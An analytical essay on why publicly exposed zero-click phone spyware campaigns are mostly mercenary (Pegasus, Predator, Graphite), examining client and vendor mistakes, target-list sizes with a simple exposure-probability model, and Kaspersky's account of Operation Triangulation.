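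Access to forensic help is uneven. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* page offers its Security Lab's services to at-risk human rights defenders, activists, journalists and members of civil society. A minister's phone is more likely to go to the government's own security service, which may classify the results. A company can hire private investigators and bind them to secrecy. An arms dealer or a foreign spy has good reason not to hand a phone to anyone. If top-tier agencies mostly target people like these, few of the phones they infect will reach a group that publishes its findings.

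AdFection shows how uneven access to help affects what becomes public. Discover-Tech's ads reached the networks of dozens of government agencies and international organisations, and Meineck and Dachwitz followed technical traces suggesting that Saudi Arabia's foreign ministry was a target. The Saudi embassy did not answer their questions. The infections that Citizen Lab documented in most detail are at Al Jazeera, which handed over its logs and agreed to be named. But the hidden victims in this example are also victims of mercenary spyware, so uneven access to help conceals some of the spyware vendors' activity as well as the intelligence agencies'.

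One way to test the explanation is to sort the nine clear zero-click campaigns by where the first sign of the attack came from:

| Source of the first sign | Mercenary spyware | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A phone belonging to a journalist, activist or civil society worker | KISMET, FORCEDENTRY, BLASTPASS | None |
| WhatsApp or Apple | Pegasus through WhatsApp, both Graphite campaigns | WhatsApp and Apple chain |
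| A company's own network | None | Operation Triangulation |
| Former insiders | None | Karma |

Without the three campaigns in the first row, mercenary spyware accounts for three of six cases, down from six of nine. The share that used bought capability, which includes Karma, falls less, from seven of nine to four of six. These figures suggest that civil society's phones account for only part of the skew toward mercenary spyware.

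The test is generous, though, because forensic groups also contributed to exposing the three mercenary campaigns in the second row. Citizen Lab helped WhatsApp identify victims in 2019, gave it information about Paragon's servers, and confirmed the Graphite infections on iPhones. Excluding every campaign that such groups helped investigate would remove all six mercenary cases, but that would go too far, since WhatsApp found the 2019 attack itself and sued NSO over it. Nine cases are too few to determine how much each contribution mattered.

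Governments and security companies have also found mercenary spyware without civil society's help. In 2022 Spain's government announced that Pegasus had infected the phones of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez and his defence minister, and Finland's foreign ministry announced Pegasus infections among its diplomats. Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries* recounts how Kaspersky caught Uzbekistan's security service using Candiru's spyware. The service had tested the spyware against Kaspersky's antivirus software and run it through an official government web domain. The discovery then led to other Candiru clients, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

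However, governments choose what to announce. By 2022, anyone checking a phone for Pegasus could use the traces that Amnesty and Citizen Lab had published, but there was no comparable public list for the agencies' implants. This affects activists' phones too, because an examiner who searches for known traces of Pegasus, Predator or Graphite could easily miss an agency's implant. Some researchers, including the security company iVerify, also look for unusual crashes that match no known spyware.

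## Are client governments caught because they are careless?

An attack can come to light because the client's officers made a mistake, because the vendor made one, or because the client didn't much mind being caught. People call all three sloppy, but better training would only help with the officers' mistakes. It wouldn't fix a flaw in the vendor's software or change the behavior of a government that expects no consequences.

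### Mistakes by the client's officers

The Uzbek security service made the worst blunders in 2018 and 2019, when it tested spyware against Kaspersky's antivirus software on Windows computers, not phones. The service's hacking unit, which Kaspersky called SandCat, had left on a setting that sent suspicious files to the company, according to Vice's *Researchers Say They Uncovered Uzbekistan Hacking Operations Due to Spectacularly Bad OPSEC*. Suppliers delivered new exploits on thumb drives, which the antivirus software scanned as soon as someone plugged them in. Kaspersky thinks it got one exploit before SandCat had used it. A developer also put a screenshot of his desktop into a test file, which showed Kaspersky the unit's next hacking platform and the addresses of its test machines.

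Operators in Serbia made the simpler mistake of reusing a phone number and a decoy website. On 14 February 2025, two journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) received Pegasus links over Viber from the same number, within about an hour of each other. According to Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025), one of them, Jelena Veljković, wasn't suspicious until she learned a colleague had received the same message. When Amnesty opened the colleague's link, it redirected to a Serbian news site that had served as the decoy in an attack on a protest leader in July 2023. Amnesty took the repetition as a sign that a single Serbian client was responsible.

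Those were one-click attacks. A zero-click attack gives an officer fewer chances to make mistakes, since nobody has to write a tempting message and the target has nothing to show a colleague. The officer can still pick a target who is likely to have their phone checked, or attack the same person too often.

### Mistakes by the vendor

NSO's clients could do nothing about the leftover files and half-deleted records that exposed FORCEDENTRY. A Reuters story in BusinessWorld apparently describes the same discovery and identifies the iPhone's owner as Saudi women's rights activist Loujain al-Hathloul.

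Intellexa exposed a client more directly. In a training video from mid-2023, one of several leaked internal files, an instructor uses the remote-support program TeamViewer to enter a client's live Predator system. TeamViewer's control panel shows code names for at least 10 apparent clients. For the next half hour, the trainees see the client's logs, which include a failed attempt to infect someone in Kazakhstan and two web addresses imitating Kazakh news sites. Amnesty International had already linked both addresses to Predator by tracking its servers. The video confirmed the link, and Amnesty concluded that the client, code-named Eagle, was Kazakhstan. The Kazakh operators may have made no mistake, since they were exposed by a leaked recording of their supplier's training session.

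Intellexa knew that investigators might link its clients to each other. An internal page from 2020, titled "OPSEC" (operational security), recommends giving each client its own encryption keys and passwords, and warns that a certificate left in the code could help forensic researchers link clients. Despite these precautions, examiners found two Predator processes with the same names on iPhones in Egypt and Greece, running from the same folder, where genuine Apple processes never run. File names and settings on the OPSEC page also matched Predator samples that Citizen Lab had captured while investigating the Egyptian case.

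The vendor's servers were recognisable too, so researchers could find a client without finding any of its victims. Around September 2021, Amnesty's scans found seven likely active Predator clients. Leaked business records show that Intellexa, Predator's vendor, had bought seven TeamViewer licences that June. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests outsiders could count the company's clients quite accurately. Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Operators Rebuild Multi-Tier Infrastructure to Target Mobile Devices* later listed 11 countries where governments probably used Predator, including Botswana and the Philippines, which nobody had publicly identified as clients before.

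### Clients who carry on after exposure

Serbia's record is hard to put down to inexperience, because the attacks have continued through three years of publicity:

| Time of attack | Target | Method | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | A protest leader | Pegasus link | December 2024 |
| 2023 | Two members of civil society | Pegasus, zero-click | November 2023 |
| February 2025 | Two BIRN journalists | Pegasus links | March 2025 |
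| December 2025 to January 2026 | A member of the student protest movement | Pegasus, zero-click | September 2026 |
| 2026 | Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade | Pegasus, route not published | October 2026 |

The two zero-click cases from 2023 came to light after Apple warned the targets and they went to the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group (Amnesty International, *Serbia*, 2023). In December 2024 Amnesty published a much longer investigation, and criminal complaints followed. The BIRN journalists received their links two months later.

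The largest wave came in 2026. Twelve people contacted the SHARE Foundation that August after warnings from Apple, and examiners found another spyware program, NoviSpy, on two more phones. SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) lists students, activists, a member of parliament and a local councillor among the 14. *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the total had reached at least 15 by October, less than a week before national elections.

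The Associated Press's *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026) notes that Serbian authorities have denied responsibility for such attacks in the past. The case against them for the Pegasus attacks rests mainly on who was attacked and how. The evidence linking them to NoviSpy is more direct, because it was developed in Serbia and the version discovered in 2024 sent stolen data to a server whose IP address belonged to the country's Security Information Agency.

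Some of the targets think they were meant to notice. Đokić called the spyware on his phone another attempt at intimidation, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Rektor Beogradskog univerziteta objavio da mu je na telefonu pronađen špijunski softver*. Veljković described the attack on her as pressure and a warning. In one of the 2026 NoviSpy cases, the television channel TV Informer disclosed private Viber messages from a phone live on air, and examiners then found the spyware on that phone. If the messages came from the spyware, somebody cared more about embarrassing the target than about keeping the surveillance secret.

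Serbia's operators seem to prefer not to be detected. They use decoy pages, and the developers of the latest NoviSpy-like program took specific steps to hide it from security experts. However, they have continued after being detected.

The student's case also suggests that an operator may lose very little by being caught. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) says that Apple had patched the iMessage exploit as of iOS 18.4.1. Apple released that version in April 2025, more than seven months before the infection. The operator was therefore probably using an exploit that no longer worked on updated phones, and had little left to lose by using it on a student.

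### The committee member

Stelios Kouloglou was an even riskier target than a Serbian protester. He was a substitute member of PEGA, the European Parliament's spyware committee. Before the committee existed, Pegasus operators had targeted three of its other members, directly or through people close to them. Anyone attacking a member's phone had to expect that the member might have it examined.

*Espionage Against the European Parliament* (Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the hacking of Kouloglou's iPhone from traces left on it. On the morning of 21 October 2022, the phone looked up an unfamiliar email address through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices. Two minutes later, a Pegasus process used mobile data. The researchers concluded that the operator had used PWNYOURHOME, a zero-click exploit that first sent malicious data to HomeKit and then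 attacked iMessage. At the time of the attack, committee members were exchanging drafts of their first report. Pegasus was active on the phone again on 6 and 7 March 2023, while they were working on the final text.

Apple had sent Kouloglou a warning on 2 March, four days before the second infection, and two more over the following 13 months. He did not recall receiving any of them. He did not contact Citizen Lab until May 2026, so the hacking went unexposed for more than three years even though he was a risky target.

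The 2022 attack on Kouloglou used an email address that had also appeared in a Pegasus campaign against Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists living in exile in Europe. Scott-Railton and colleagues believe each such address belonged to a single operator, so they think one client was behind both. It is not public whether the client or NSO chose the address, so either could have made the mistake of reusing it. The infections occurred in both Greece and Belgium, which suggests a licence covering several EU countries. But the researchers named no government and found no sign that Greece was responsible.

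### Who pays when an attack is exposed

Whichever government hacked Kouloglou has faced no public consequences. Three years after his committee issued its recommendations, European leaders had still not implemented them, according to Amnesty International USA (2026). In Serbia, the criminal complaints over NoviSpy are still pending.

Vendors have more to lose from exposure than their clients do. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021 and later imposed sanctions on Intellexa. Yet Intellexa kept finding new exploits. Red Hot Cyber's *Intellexa Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities with Spyware* (2025) quotes Google's assessment that Intellexa was one of the most prolific vendors exploiting zero-days, perhaps the most. A client whose exploit stops working can therefore expect a replacement.

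Sharing the cost of an exploit chain weakens each client's incentive to protect it. Suppose, for illustration, that a chain costs €4 million to replace and a vendor's 20 clients share that cost equally through their fees. A client that exposes the chain bears €200,000 of the cost, whereas an agency that owns its chain bears all €4 million. A precaution that costs €500,000 and is sure to prevent one such loss is therefore worth buying for the agency but not for the client. The 20 clients would be better off as a group if any client that would otherwise expose the chain bought the precaution, but that client would lose money by doing so.

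A vendor could drop careless clients. Something like this may have happened to SandCat, which began developing its own hacking platform around the time its exploits were being discovered. Kaspersky researcher Brian Bartholomew suspected that SandCat's suppliers had become fed up with it, though Vice also mentions budget cuts and a desire to build tools in-house as possible reasons.

A vendor that wants to protect its exploits may still be unwilling to give up a paying government, as Serbia's case suggests. After Amnesty documented abuses there, Cellebrite, which makes tools for extracting data from seized phones, announced that it would suspend customers in the country. NSO declined to say whether Serbia was a client but defended it as "a significantly democratic and free country", and Pegasus infections continued.

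### One discovery, many operators

When several governments use the same exploit, one careless government can expose it and make it useless to the others. According to Vice, brokers charge more for exclusive use of an exploit than for one that other customers also get. Governments that choose the cheaper option rely on strangers to use the exploit carefully.

In October 2018, Kaspersky found malware called Chainshot on a computer in the Middle East. Researchers had linked earlier Chainshot attacks to groups from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but this one used unfamiliar servers, which led Kaspersky to SandCat. Kaspersky eventually found four zero-days that SandCat had. SandCat kept getting new ones, but each time one was fixed, the Saudi and Emirati groups lost it too. "All it takes is one sloppy customer," Bartholomew told Vice. Kaspersky believed that NSO and Candiru had supplied the exploits,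 but it gave Vice no evidence, and NSO said it did not make products like Chainshot for PCs.

Governments that buy from different vendors can lose their spyware to the same patch. In 2021 QuaDream, a smaller Israeli vendor, exploited many of the same iPhone flaws as NSO's FORCEDENTRY, according to the Reuters reporters Bing and Satter. When Apple fixed the flaws that September, both companies' spyware stopped working. NSO said it had not cooperated with QuaDream, and two of the reporters' sources said the companies had developed their attacks separately. But the companies had employed some of the same engineers, and several governments, including Saudi Arabia and Mexico, bought from both.

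An attacker can lose an exploit without being exposed. Apple's fix disabled QuaDream's attack, but the public learned of the company's role only months later, through Reuters' sources. A top-tier agency using the same flaws would have lost them on the same day, but Reuters might have had no sources willing to talk about it. Fixing a shared flaw therefore affects every attacker who uses it, while the servers and file names shared by a vendor's clients identify only those clients.

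One mistake by SandCat or one leaked Intellexa video can expose governments whose own officers did everything right, so a long list of exposed clients is not evidence that all of them were careless.

### How much carelessness can explain

Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason that mercenary spyware dominates the record, because spyware's share has grown even as vendors have become more careful. According to Charrier and colleagues, the share of zero-days that Google attributes to vendors and their clients had been growing for several years before it overtook that of state espionage groups in 2025.

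That objection is not decisive, because vendors may have gained business so quickly that researchers caught more of their attacks even though each attack was harder to catch. There are also signs that precautions work. Recorded Future (2024) found that by 2024 Predator's operators had added another layer to the chain of servers that hides them. Predator activity then seemed to slow in 2025, but The Record's *Researchers find Predator spyware is being used in several countries, including Iraq* cautions that the operators may only have become harder to find because they changed how they named their web domains. Better security probably does keep some attacks from being discovered, which means that some of the known attacks were probably discovered because security was worse.

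Nor are top-tier agencies free of mistakes, and some have lost their tools to outsiders. Any difference in care is one of degree.

The six clear mercenary campaigns are a better guide to how much each kind of carelessness matters. No public account traces the discovery of any of them to a technical mistake by a client's officers. Vendors' habits helped researchers in three of them. KISMET and the Graphite attacks through WhatsApp used recognisable servers, and FORCEDENTRY left files behind. In the other three, a platform noticed the attack or an examiner found it on a phone.

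Officers' blunders explain very little of the skew towards mercenary spyware in exposed zero-click cases. Better training for officers in Belgrade, for example, would not have stopped Apple from warning the students. The vendors' recognisable tools explain more of the skew, perhaps as much as half, although six cases can't support a precise figure. Clients' indifference matters less directly, because it leads them to keep attacking journalists and activists after researchers have started watching for such attacks.

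## How much do the numbers of operators and targets explain?

An exploit used against 1,400 people gives investigators 70 times as many chances to catch it as one used against 20, so a vendor's clients would get caught more often even if they were as careful as a top-tier agency. Most zero-click campaigns may also be mercenary, because many more governments buy phone-hacking tools than build them.

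### The chance of exposure

Suppose operators use one exploit against *n* people, and each attack has the same small probability, *q*, of exposing the campaign. That probability has to cover every step of exposure, from detection to attribution. The chance that a single attack does not expose the campaign is 1 − *q*. If the attacks are independent, so that discovering one makes discovering another no more or less likely, the chance that none of them exposes it is 1 − *q* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of exposure is whatever remains:

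P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Nobody has measured *q*, so every value of it used here is illustrative. The figure of 20 targets for an agency's campaign is also illustrative, but 1,400 is roughly the number of WhatsApp users whom NSO's clients attacked in 2019.

If one attack in a thousand leads to exposure, the campaign with 1,400 targets has about a 75% chance of exposure and the campaign with 20 has about 2%. Should agencies and vendors' clients run equal numbers of such campaigns, the public record would contain about 38 mercenary campaigns for every agency campaign, with no difference in skill. Other values of *q* give very different results:

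| Chance that one attack leads to exposure (illustrative) | 1,400 targets | 20 targets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 13% | 0.2% | 65 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 75% | 2% | 38 to 1 |
| 1% | almost 100% | 18% | 5.5 to 1 |
| 5% | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 to 1 |

When exposure is very rare, the ratio approaches 70 to 1, the ratio of the target counts (1,400 to 20). As exposure becomes more common, the large campaign is almost certain to come to light while the small one's chance keeps rising, so the ratio shrinks. Long target lists therefore explain much of the skew if investigators catch very few attacks, but little of it if they catch one in twenty.

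The ratios also assume that both campaigns' targets are equally likely to notice something, but an agency's targets may be monitored more closely for attacks. If *q* is 5% for them, a campaign against 20 people has a 64% chance of exposure, compared with 75% for a campaign against 1,400 people at 0.1%. Operation Triangulation, which reached employees of a security company, may have been such a campaign. Officials and executives may have good security teams too, but a team that keeps its discoveries private doesn't raise *q*.

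### The WhatsApp campaign of 2019

The best evidence on the size of a mercenary campaign comes from WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO. The Record's *1,400 Pegasus spyware infections detailed in WhatsApp’s lawsuit filings* describes a series of exploits NSO built for the app. Customers used the first, Heaven, in 2018, until WhatsApp updates broke it that September and December. NSO replaced it with Eden in February 2019, and admitted that Eden was used in the attacks WhatsApp observed on about 1,400 devices that May. In December 2024, a federal court in California found NSO liable for hacking and breach of contract, according to EPIC's *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers* (2024).

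A court exhibit lists the locations of 1,223 of the targets across 51 countries. heise online's *Court names details of 1223 attacks on WhatsApp users with Pegasus spyware* dates the attacks to April and May 2019, so clients attacked all these people within about two months.

| Where the targets were | Number |
|---|---|
| Mexico | 456 |
| India | 100 |
| Bahrain | 82 |
| Morocco | 69 |
| Pakistan | 58 |
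| Indonesia | 54 |
| Israel | 51 |
| Uzbekistan | 43 |
| Algeria | 38 |
| Cyprus | 31 |
| Turkey | 26 |
| Spain | 21 |
| The other 39 countries together | 194 |

CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* lists 423 targets in Mexico, but several other reports give 456. Either way, about a third or more of the targets were in that one country.

A target's location does not identify the client. CTech reports that 11 of the targets were in Syria, where NSO is not allowed to sell Pegasus. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawyer names spyware customers in 2019 WhatsApp hack lawsuit*, NSO's lawyer told the court that the evidence named at least eight customers, and the lawyer mentioned Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan.

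Suppose eight clients had divided the 1,400 targets equally, with 175 each. With *q* at 0.1%, a client that used an exploit no other client had on its 175 targets would face a 16% chance of exposure. If all eight shared one exploit, each would face the group's 75% chance that somebody discovers it, even if all eight were careful.

Vendors have a commercial reason to share exploits this widely. A one-year Pegasus licence cost up to $6.8 million, according to Slashdot's *Court Documents*, and CTech reports that NSO earned $61.71 million from the WhatsApp exploits from the second quarter of 2018 to the second quarter of 2020. Each new customer brings in revenue and adds targets. An agency that builds an exploit for its own use gains nothing by sharing it with fifty other services.

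Even the figure of 1,400 covers only part of what NSO's clients did through WhatsApp. NSO's head of research and development testified that Pegasus had targeted "between hundreds and tens of thousands" of devices, a range too wide to be much use. Security researcher Runa Sandvik, quoted by heise online, said that news coverage usually misses victims who were never notified, whose phones were never checked or who kept quiet.

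### Long lists and short ones

In June 2022, NSO's general counsel, Chaim Gelfand, told a European Parliament hearing that Pegasus had about 12,000 to 13,000 targets a year across all customers (transcript in Meister, *Staatstrojaner Pegasus wird alle 40 Minuten eingesetzt*). NSO then had fewer than 50 customers, down from about 60 in 45 countries, so the average customer had at least 240 targets a year. Some of these attacks must have needed a click, though Amnesty International found that Pegasus generally uses a zero-click method when it has one that works on the target's phone.

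Gelfand rejected a much larger number at the same hearing. In 2021 a group of news organisations led by the nonprofit Forbidden Stories reported on a leaked list of phone numbers that NSO's clients had selected since 2016. Forbidden Stories' *Pegasus Project* page puts the list at more than 50,000 numbers. Gelfand called that total "entirely implausible" given how many licences NSO had granted, and denied that the list came from Pegasus.

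The length of the list is no reason to dismiss it, because at his own figure of 12,500 targets a year, NSO's customers would reach 50,000 in four years. The comparison is rough, since one person can be a target in several years and a client can enter a number without ever attacking the phone.

Matches with documents from the WhatsApp case are also strong evidence that the list records real activity on Pegasus systems. Amnesty International matched parts of the list to two systems that NSO used for sales demonstrations. One of the numbers belonged to an American phone that an NSO sales representative used. According to the list, somebody selected that number on 9 May 2019, the same day the representative sent colleagues a screenshot of a failed attempt to infect the phone. The matches also show that some entries were tests, so the 50,000 numbers on the list did not all belong to victims.

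One client may account for a fifth of the list. *Moroccan King and Royal Family Targeted by Pegasus Spyware, Investigation Reveals* mentions accusations that Morocco selected about 10,000 of the numbers. A client that attacked that many people would have a 63% chance of being exposed even if each attack had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it.

Paragon's clients used their WhatsApp exploit much more sparingly. WhatsApp detected attempts against about 90 people in more than two dozen countries, according to a Reuters story published by Ada Derana, *Meta’s WhatsApp says spyware company Paragon targeted users in two dozen countries*. Schneier (2025) noted in *Journalists and Civil Society Members Using WhatsApp Targeted by Paragon Spyware* that WhatsApp could not identify the clients responsible. In a letter asking Paragon for comment, Citizen Lab (2025) listed suspected operators in six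 countries. If those six and Italy, a known client, had shared the 90 targets equally, each would have had about 13. That is fewer than the 20 assumed for an agency, so a vendor's client doesn't necessarily have a long target list.

With *q* at 0.1%, a campaign with 90 targets, like Paragon's, would have only a 9% chance of exposure. Investigators may have been lucky with Paragon, but they also caught the 2025 attacks on WhatsApp and Apple devices, whose operator is unknown and which led to fewer than 200 notifications. There may be many small campaigns, of which these two happened to surface, or platforms may now catch far more than one attack in a thousand. If *q* is about 1%, Paragon's campaign had a 60% chance of exposure, and a campaign with 1,400 targets is between 5 and 6 times as likely to be exposed as one with 20, rather than 38 times.

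### How many phones do agencies hack?

No top-tier agency has published how many phones it attacks. The few official figures count legal permissions, which are a poor guide to the number of targets.

According to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*, from Britain's surveillance watchdog, ministers issued 92 warrants in 2024 for acts abroad by GCHQ and the Secret Intelligence Service. These acts can include much besides hacking. Warrants for "bulk equipment interference", the legal term for hacking on a large scale, numbered fewer than 30 in each year from 2019 to 2024, including renewals. A single bulk warrant can cover a great many devices, so the small numbers don't mean that GCHQ has few targets.

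The French figures are larger. France's oversight commission issued 5,715 opinions in 2024 on requests to collect data from computers and phones, up from 2,418 in 2020, according to the parliamentary intelligence committee, the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026). The committee warns that an opinion doesn't mean anyone used the technique. Compromising a device is also only one of several methods in the category. If each opinion did stand for one hacked phone, France alone would have had nearly half as many targets as all of NSO's customers together. The committee describes the technique as complex, expensive and labour-intensive, and considers it impracticable at the scale the services need.

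Neither country says how many of these operations used zero-click exploits, or whether the exploits were developed in-house. The assumption that an agency's campaign has about 20 targets therefore has little evidence behind it. That number is reasonable for an exploit reserved for a few foreign officials, but an agency tracking members of a terrorist group might have hundreds of targets.

### More buyers than builders

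Mercenary spyware campaigns are easier to find because they have long target lists. A simpler explanation for why they account for most exposed cases is that there are more of them than campaigns by top-tier intelligence agencies.

About 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion software. SMEX (2025), a Lebanese digital rights group, cites a lower figure from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which found that over a third of countries bought spyware or similar technology between 2011 and 2023. Far fewer states can build a zero-click exploit chain and keep replacing it as phone makers fix the flaws it uses.

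Counting countries also understates the number of operators. NDTV reported that NSO had 22 customers in 12 European Union countries in 2022, because several agencies in some countries used Pegasus. Britain or Israel may have one or two services with top exploits of their own, but in a country that buys spyware, the police, the domestic security service and the military can each have a separate license.

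NSO's customers targeted 12,500 people each year. If ten agencies in the world can regularly run zero-click attacks with their own tools, which is a guess, each would need to attack 1,250 people a year to match that total. That isn't impossible for a large service, but it is more than 60 times the 20 targets assumed for one campaign, and the comparison leaves out every other vendor's customers. Mercenary spyware is therefore probably responsible for most zero-click attacks on phones, measured by the number of people attacked.

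The answer is less clear for exploits. Dozens of governments can share one Pegasus exploit, and the six clear mercenary campaigns in the public record came from two vendors. If ten agencies each used two exploit chains of their own, they would have 20 in total, possibly more than all the vendors had in service. Mercenary spyware could therefore account for most victims even if agencies account for most exploits.

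If mercenary campaigns are both more common and easier to expose, the two effects multiply. If there were twice as many mercenary campaigns as agency campaigns, and each was 38 times as likely to be exposed, there would be 76 mercenary exposures for every agency exposure.

### When one discovery leads to another

The formula treats each attack as a separate chance of discovery, but investigators tend to find attacks in groups. WhatsApp found the 1,400 targets together, and one monitored phone led Citizen Lab to dozens of others at Al Jazeera.

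If discovering one attack often leads investigators to others, additional targets add less risk of exposure than the formula implies. Suppose the 1,400 people fall into 140 groups of ten, and investigators find either everyone in a group or no one. With a 0.1% chance of discovery for each group, the campaign's chance of exposure is 13% instead of 75%. An agency with 20 unconnected targets still faces about a 2% chance, so the ratio falls from 38 to 1 to less than 7 to 1. But if the agency's targets also form groups, such as the staff of two offices, its chance falls to 0.2% and the ratio rises to 65 to 1. Grouped discoveries can therefore reduce or increase the skew, depending on whose targets are grouped.

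A phone maker or platform can also find an exploit without any help from a target. Suppose the chance of this is 10% however many people the operator attacks, so an agency can't reduce it by choosing fewer targets. With *q* again at 0.1% for each target, the large campaign's chance of exposure rises from 75% to 78%, while the small one's rises from 2% to 12%. The ratio again falls below 7 to 1.

Discovering one client's attacks can also help investigators find another's. NSO limits this by keeping its clients separate, and in hundreds of cases Amnesty International has never seen two clients share an attack account or web domain. An account found on one phone can therefore lead investigators to the same client's other victims, but not directly to another client.

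Spyware vendors' clients share exploits, and Charrier and colleagues report that Chinese espionage groups increasingly do so too. If several groups use the same exploit, each group's targets add to the chance that it will be discovered, just as the targets of NSO's clients do.

### What one exposed campaign can tell

The expected number of exposed campaigns is the number of campaigns multiplied by the chance of exposing each one. Outsiders see only the result, and many combinations give the same result. Each row in the following table, made up for illustration, would on average produce six exposed mercenary campaigns and one exposed agency campaign:

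| Explanation | Mercenary campaigns | Agency campaigns | Agencies' true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies are very hard to catch | 8, with a 75% chance of exposure | 50, with a 2% chance | 86% |
| Agencies run fewer campaigns and are harder to catch | 8, with a 75% chance | 4, with a 25% chance | 33% |
| Agencies run far fewer campaigns | 60, with a 10% chance | 10, with a 10% chance | 14% |

Agencies run most of the campaigns in the first row and about one in seven in the last, yet the public record would look the same in both cases. Finding a few more campaigns wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the numbers of agency and mercenary campaigns in any row could be increased in proportion to match the larger record.

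The small number of cases adds to the uncertainty. Suppose Triangulation was an agency's work and is the only agency campaign exposed so far. If each agency campaign has a 2% chance of exposure, the best estimate is that there have been 50. With one exposure observed, the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur, gives a 95% interval of about 0.025 to 5.57 for the expected number of exposures. Dividing both ends by the 2% chance of exposure gives a range of about 1 to 279 campaigns.

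With a 64% chance of exposure, the same single case would suggest only one or two campaigns, and no more than about nine. If Triangulation was not an agency's work, the record contains no agency campaigns, but there could still have been as many as 184 if each had a 2% chance of exposure. The real uncertainty is greater, because these intervals wrongly assume that the chance of exposure is known and that exposures are independent.

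The ratio of mercenary to agency exposures is just as uncertain. A record of seven campaigns with bought tools and none firmly tied to an agency is compatible with a ratio of 38 to 1, but also with a much smaller one. If the underlying ratio were only six to one, all seven exposures would still be mercenary about a third of the time.

Better estimates would need evidence from outside the list of exposed campaigns. WhatsApp and Apple could provide some by publishing how many separate operators they detect and how many people each one targets, without naming any attacker. Those figures would leave out operators that neither company detects, but they would show whether short target lists are as rare among the attacks the companies detect as among those publicly exposed.

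## What do the iPhone campaigns tied to the Five Eyes show?

Operation Triangulation is the only one of the nine clear zero-click campaigns that a government has publicly blamed on a top-tier agency. The attackers infected iPhones belonging to Kaspersky employees, and Russia says the attackers were American. In 2026 Kaspersky found an updated version of some of Triangulation's code in Coruna, a set of iPhone exploits that had ended up with criminals in China. Two former employees of an American defence contractor say their company built at least part of Coruna. This is the best public evidence of how a Five Eyes agency may hack phones, though it does not prove that one ran Triangulation.

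### An invisible message

Kaspersky (2023) announced the campaign on 1 June 2023. The oldest traces it had found dated from 2019, and the attacks were still going on. That December three of the company's researchers, Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), described the whole exploit chain, which used four zero-days:

1. The target's iPhone received an iMessage with a malicious attachment. The message was malformed, so the phone showed no alert.
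2. iMessage processed the attachment, which exploited a flaw in an obscure font instruction that dated from the early 1990s. The attackers could now run code on the phone.
3. About 11,000 lines of JavaScript exploited a second flaw, in how the kernel maps memory. This let the attackers read and change the phone's entire physical memory.
4. Newer iPhones have a hardware barrier around the most sensitive parts of kernel memory. The attackers got past it with a hardware feature that Apple had never documented.
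5. The code then erased traces of the attack and opened an invisible Safari window, which loaded a web page. If the phone passed a series of checks, the page sent an exploit for Safari, followed by another kernel exploit and eventually the implant.

The attackers already had full control after the fourth step and could have installed their spyware then. Breaking in again through Safari let them inspect the phone before they sent it the rest of their tools.

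The hardware feature puzzled the researchers most. The attackers could make the chip change protected memory directly by writing to certain addresses on it. Each write needed a matching check value, which the attackers calculated with a table of numbers. The iPhone's own software did not use these addresses, and Larin found no reference to them in Apple's firmware or published source code. In January 2024 the hardware hacker Hector Martin worked out that the check value was an error-correcting code. This suggested that Apple's engineers had used the feature to test the chip's cache, a small store of fast memory.

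An attacker could in principle have discovered all this by experiment, but would have had to work out many unknowns at once. Larin and colleagues also considered that someone might have revealed the information by mistake. Either way, the attacker's use of the feature suggests great skill or unusual access, but it doesn't show which country the attacker worked for.

### Efforts to stay hidden

The attackers took more precautions than the known Pegasus operators. Before the implant arrived, two programs that Kaspersky calls validators checked whether the phone might belong to a security researcher. The first drew a yellow triangle, which gave the campaign its name, and measured how the phone displayed it to help identify the device. The second deleted crash logs and searched the phone's databases for traces of the malicious message.

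The operators then went through the infected phone themselves. They copied any logs that might reveal the attack and deleted the originals. They could set the microphone to stop recording when the owner turned on the screen. The implant existed only in memory and removed itself after 30 days unless the operators extended that period, according to Paganini (2023) in *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature*.

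Parts of the code were also old. Some modules could handle versions of iOS before 8.0, which were in wide use only until about 2015. So the developers had probably been writing iPhone spyware for years before the earliest known infection, though they may have taken old code from someone else.

Even so, the clean-up left traces. It deleted the attachment but left an empty folder with a new modification date. The phone's record of network use also listed a program called BackupAgent, which Apple had retired years earlier. The same kind of record had revealed Pegasus in the FORCEDENTRY case. To find and erase the malicious messages, the second validator carried a scrambled list of the 40 Apple accounts that had sent them. Kaspersky unscrambled most of the list, so one captured program revealed accounts used against many targets.

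### Caught on the office Wi-Fi

In early 2023, Kaspersky's network monitoring picked up odd traffic from several iPhones at its Moscow headquarters. According to Kaspersky, each phone downloaded what looked like a small iMessage attachment, contacted an unfamiliar server for less than a minute, and then connected to another for longer. The traffic was encrypted, so staff could see the pattern but not the content. The traffic from a phone stopped when it restarted.

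The investigators assumed that the attackers could read their messages and listen through their phones, so they met in person, with the phones in airplane mode or sometimes in radio-blocking bags. They searched phone backups for leftover files like those that had exposed FORCEDENTRY, but found none.

The implant did not survive a restart, so the attackers had to keep reinfecting the phones, which gave Kaspersky's investigators repeated chances to capture the attack. They routed traffic from several previously infected phones through a server that could decrypt and alter some of it. When the attackers returned, the investigators captured one stage of the attack, changed its encryption so that they could read the next stage, and waited for another infection.

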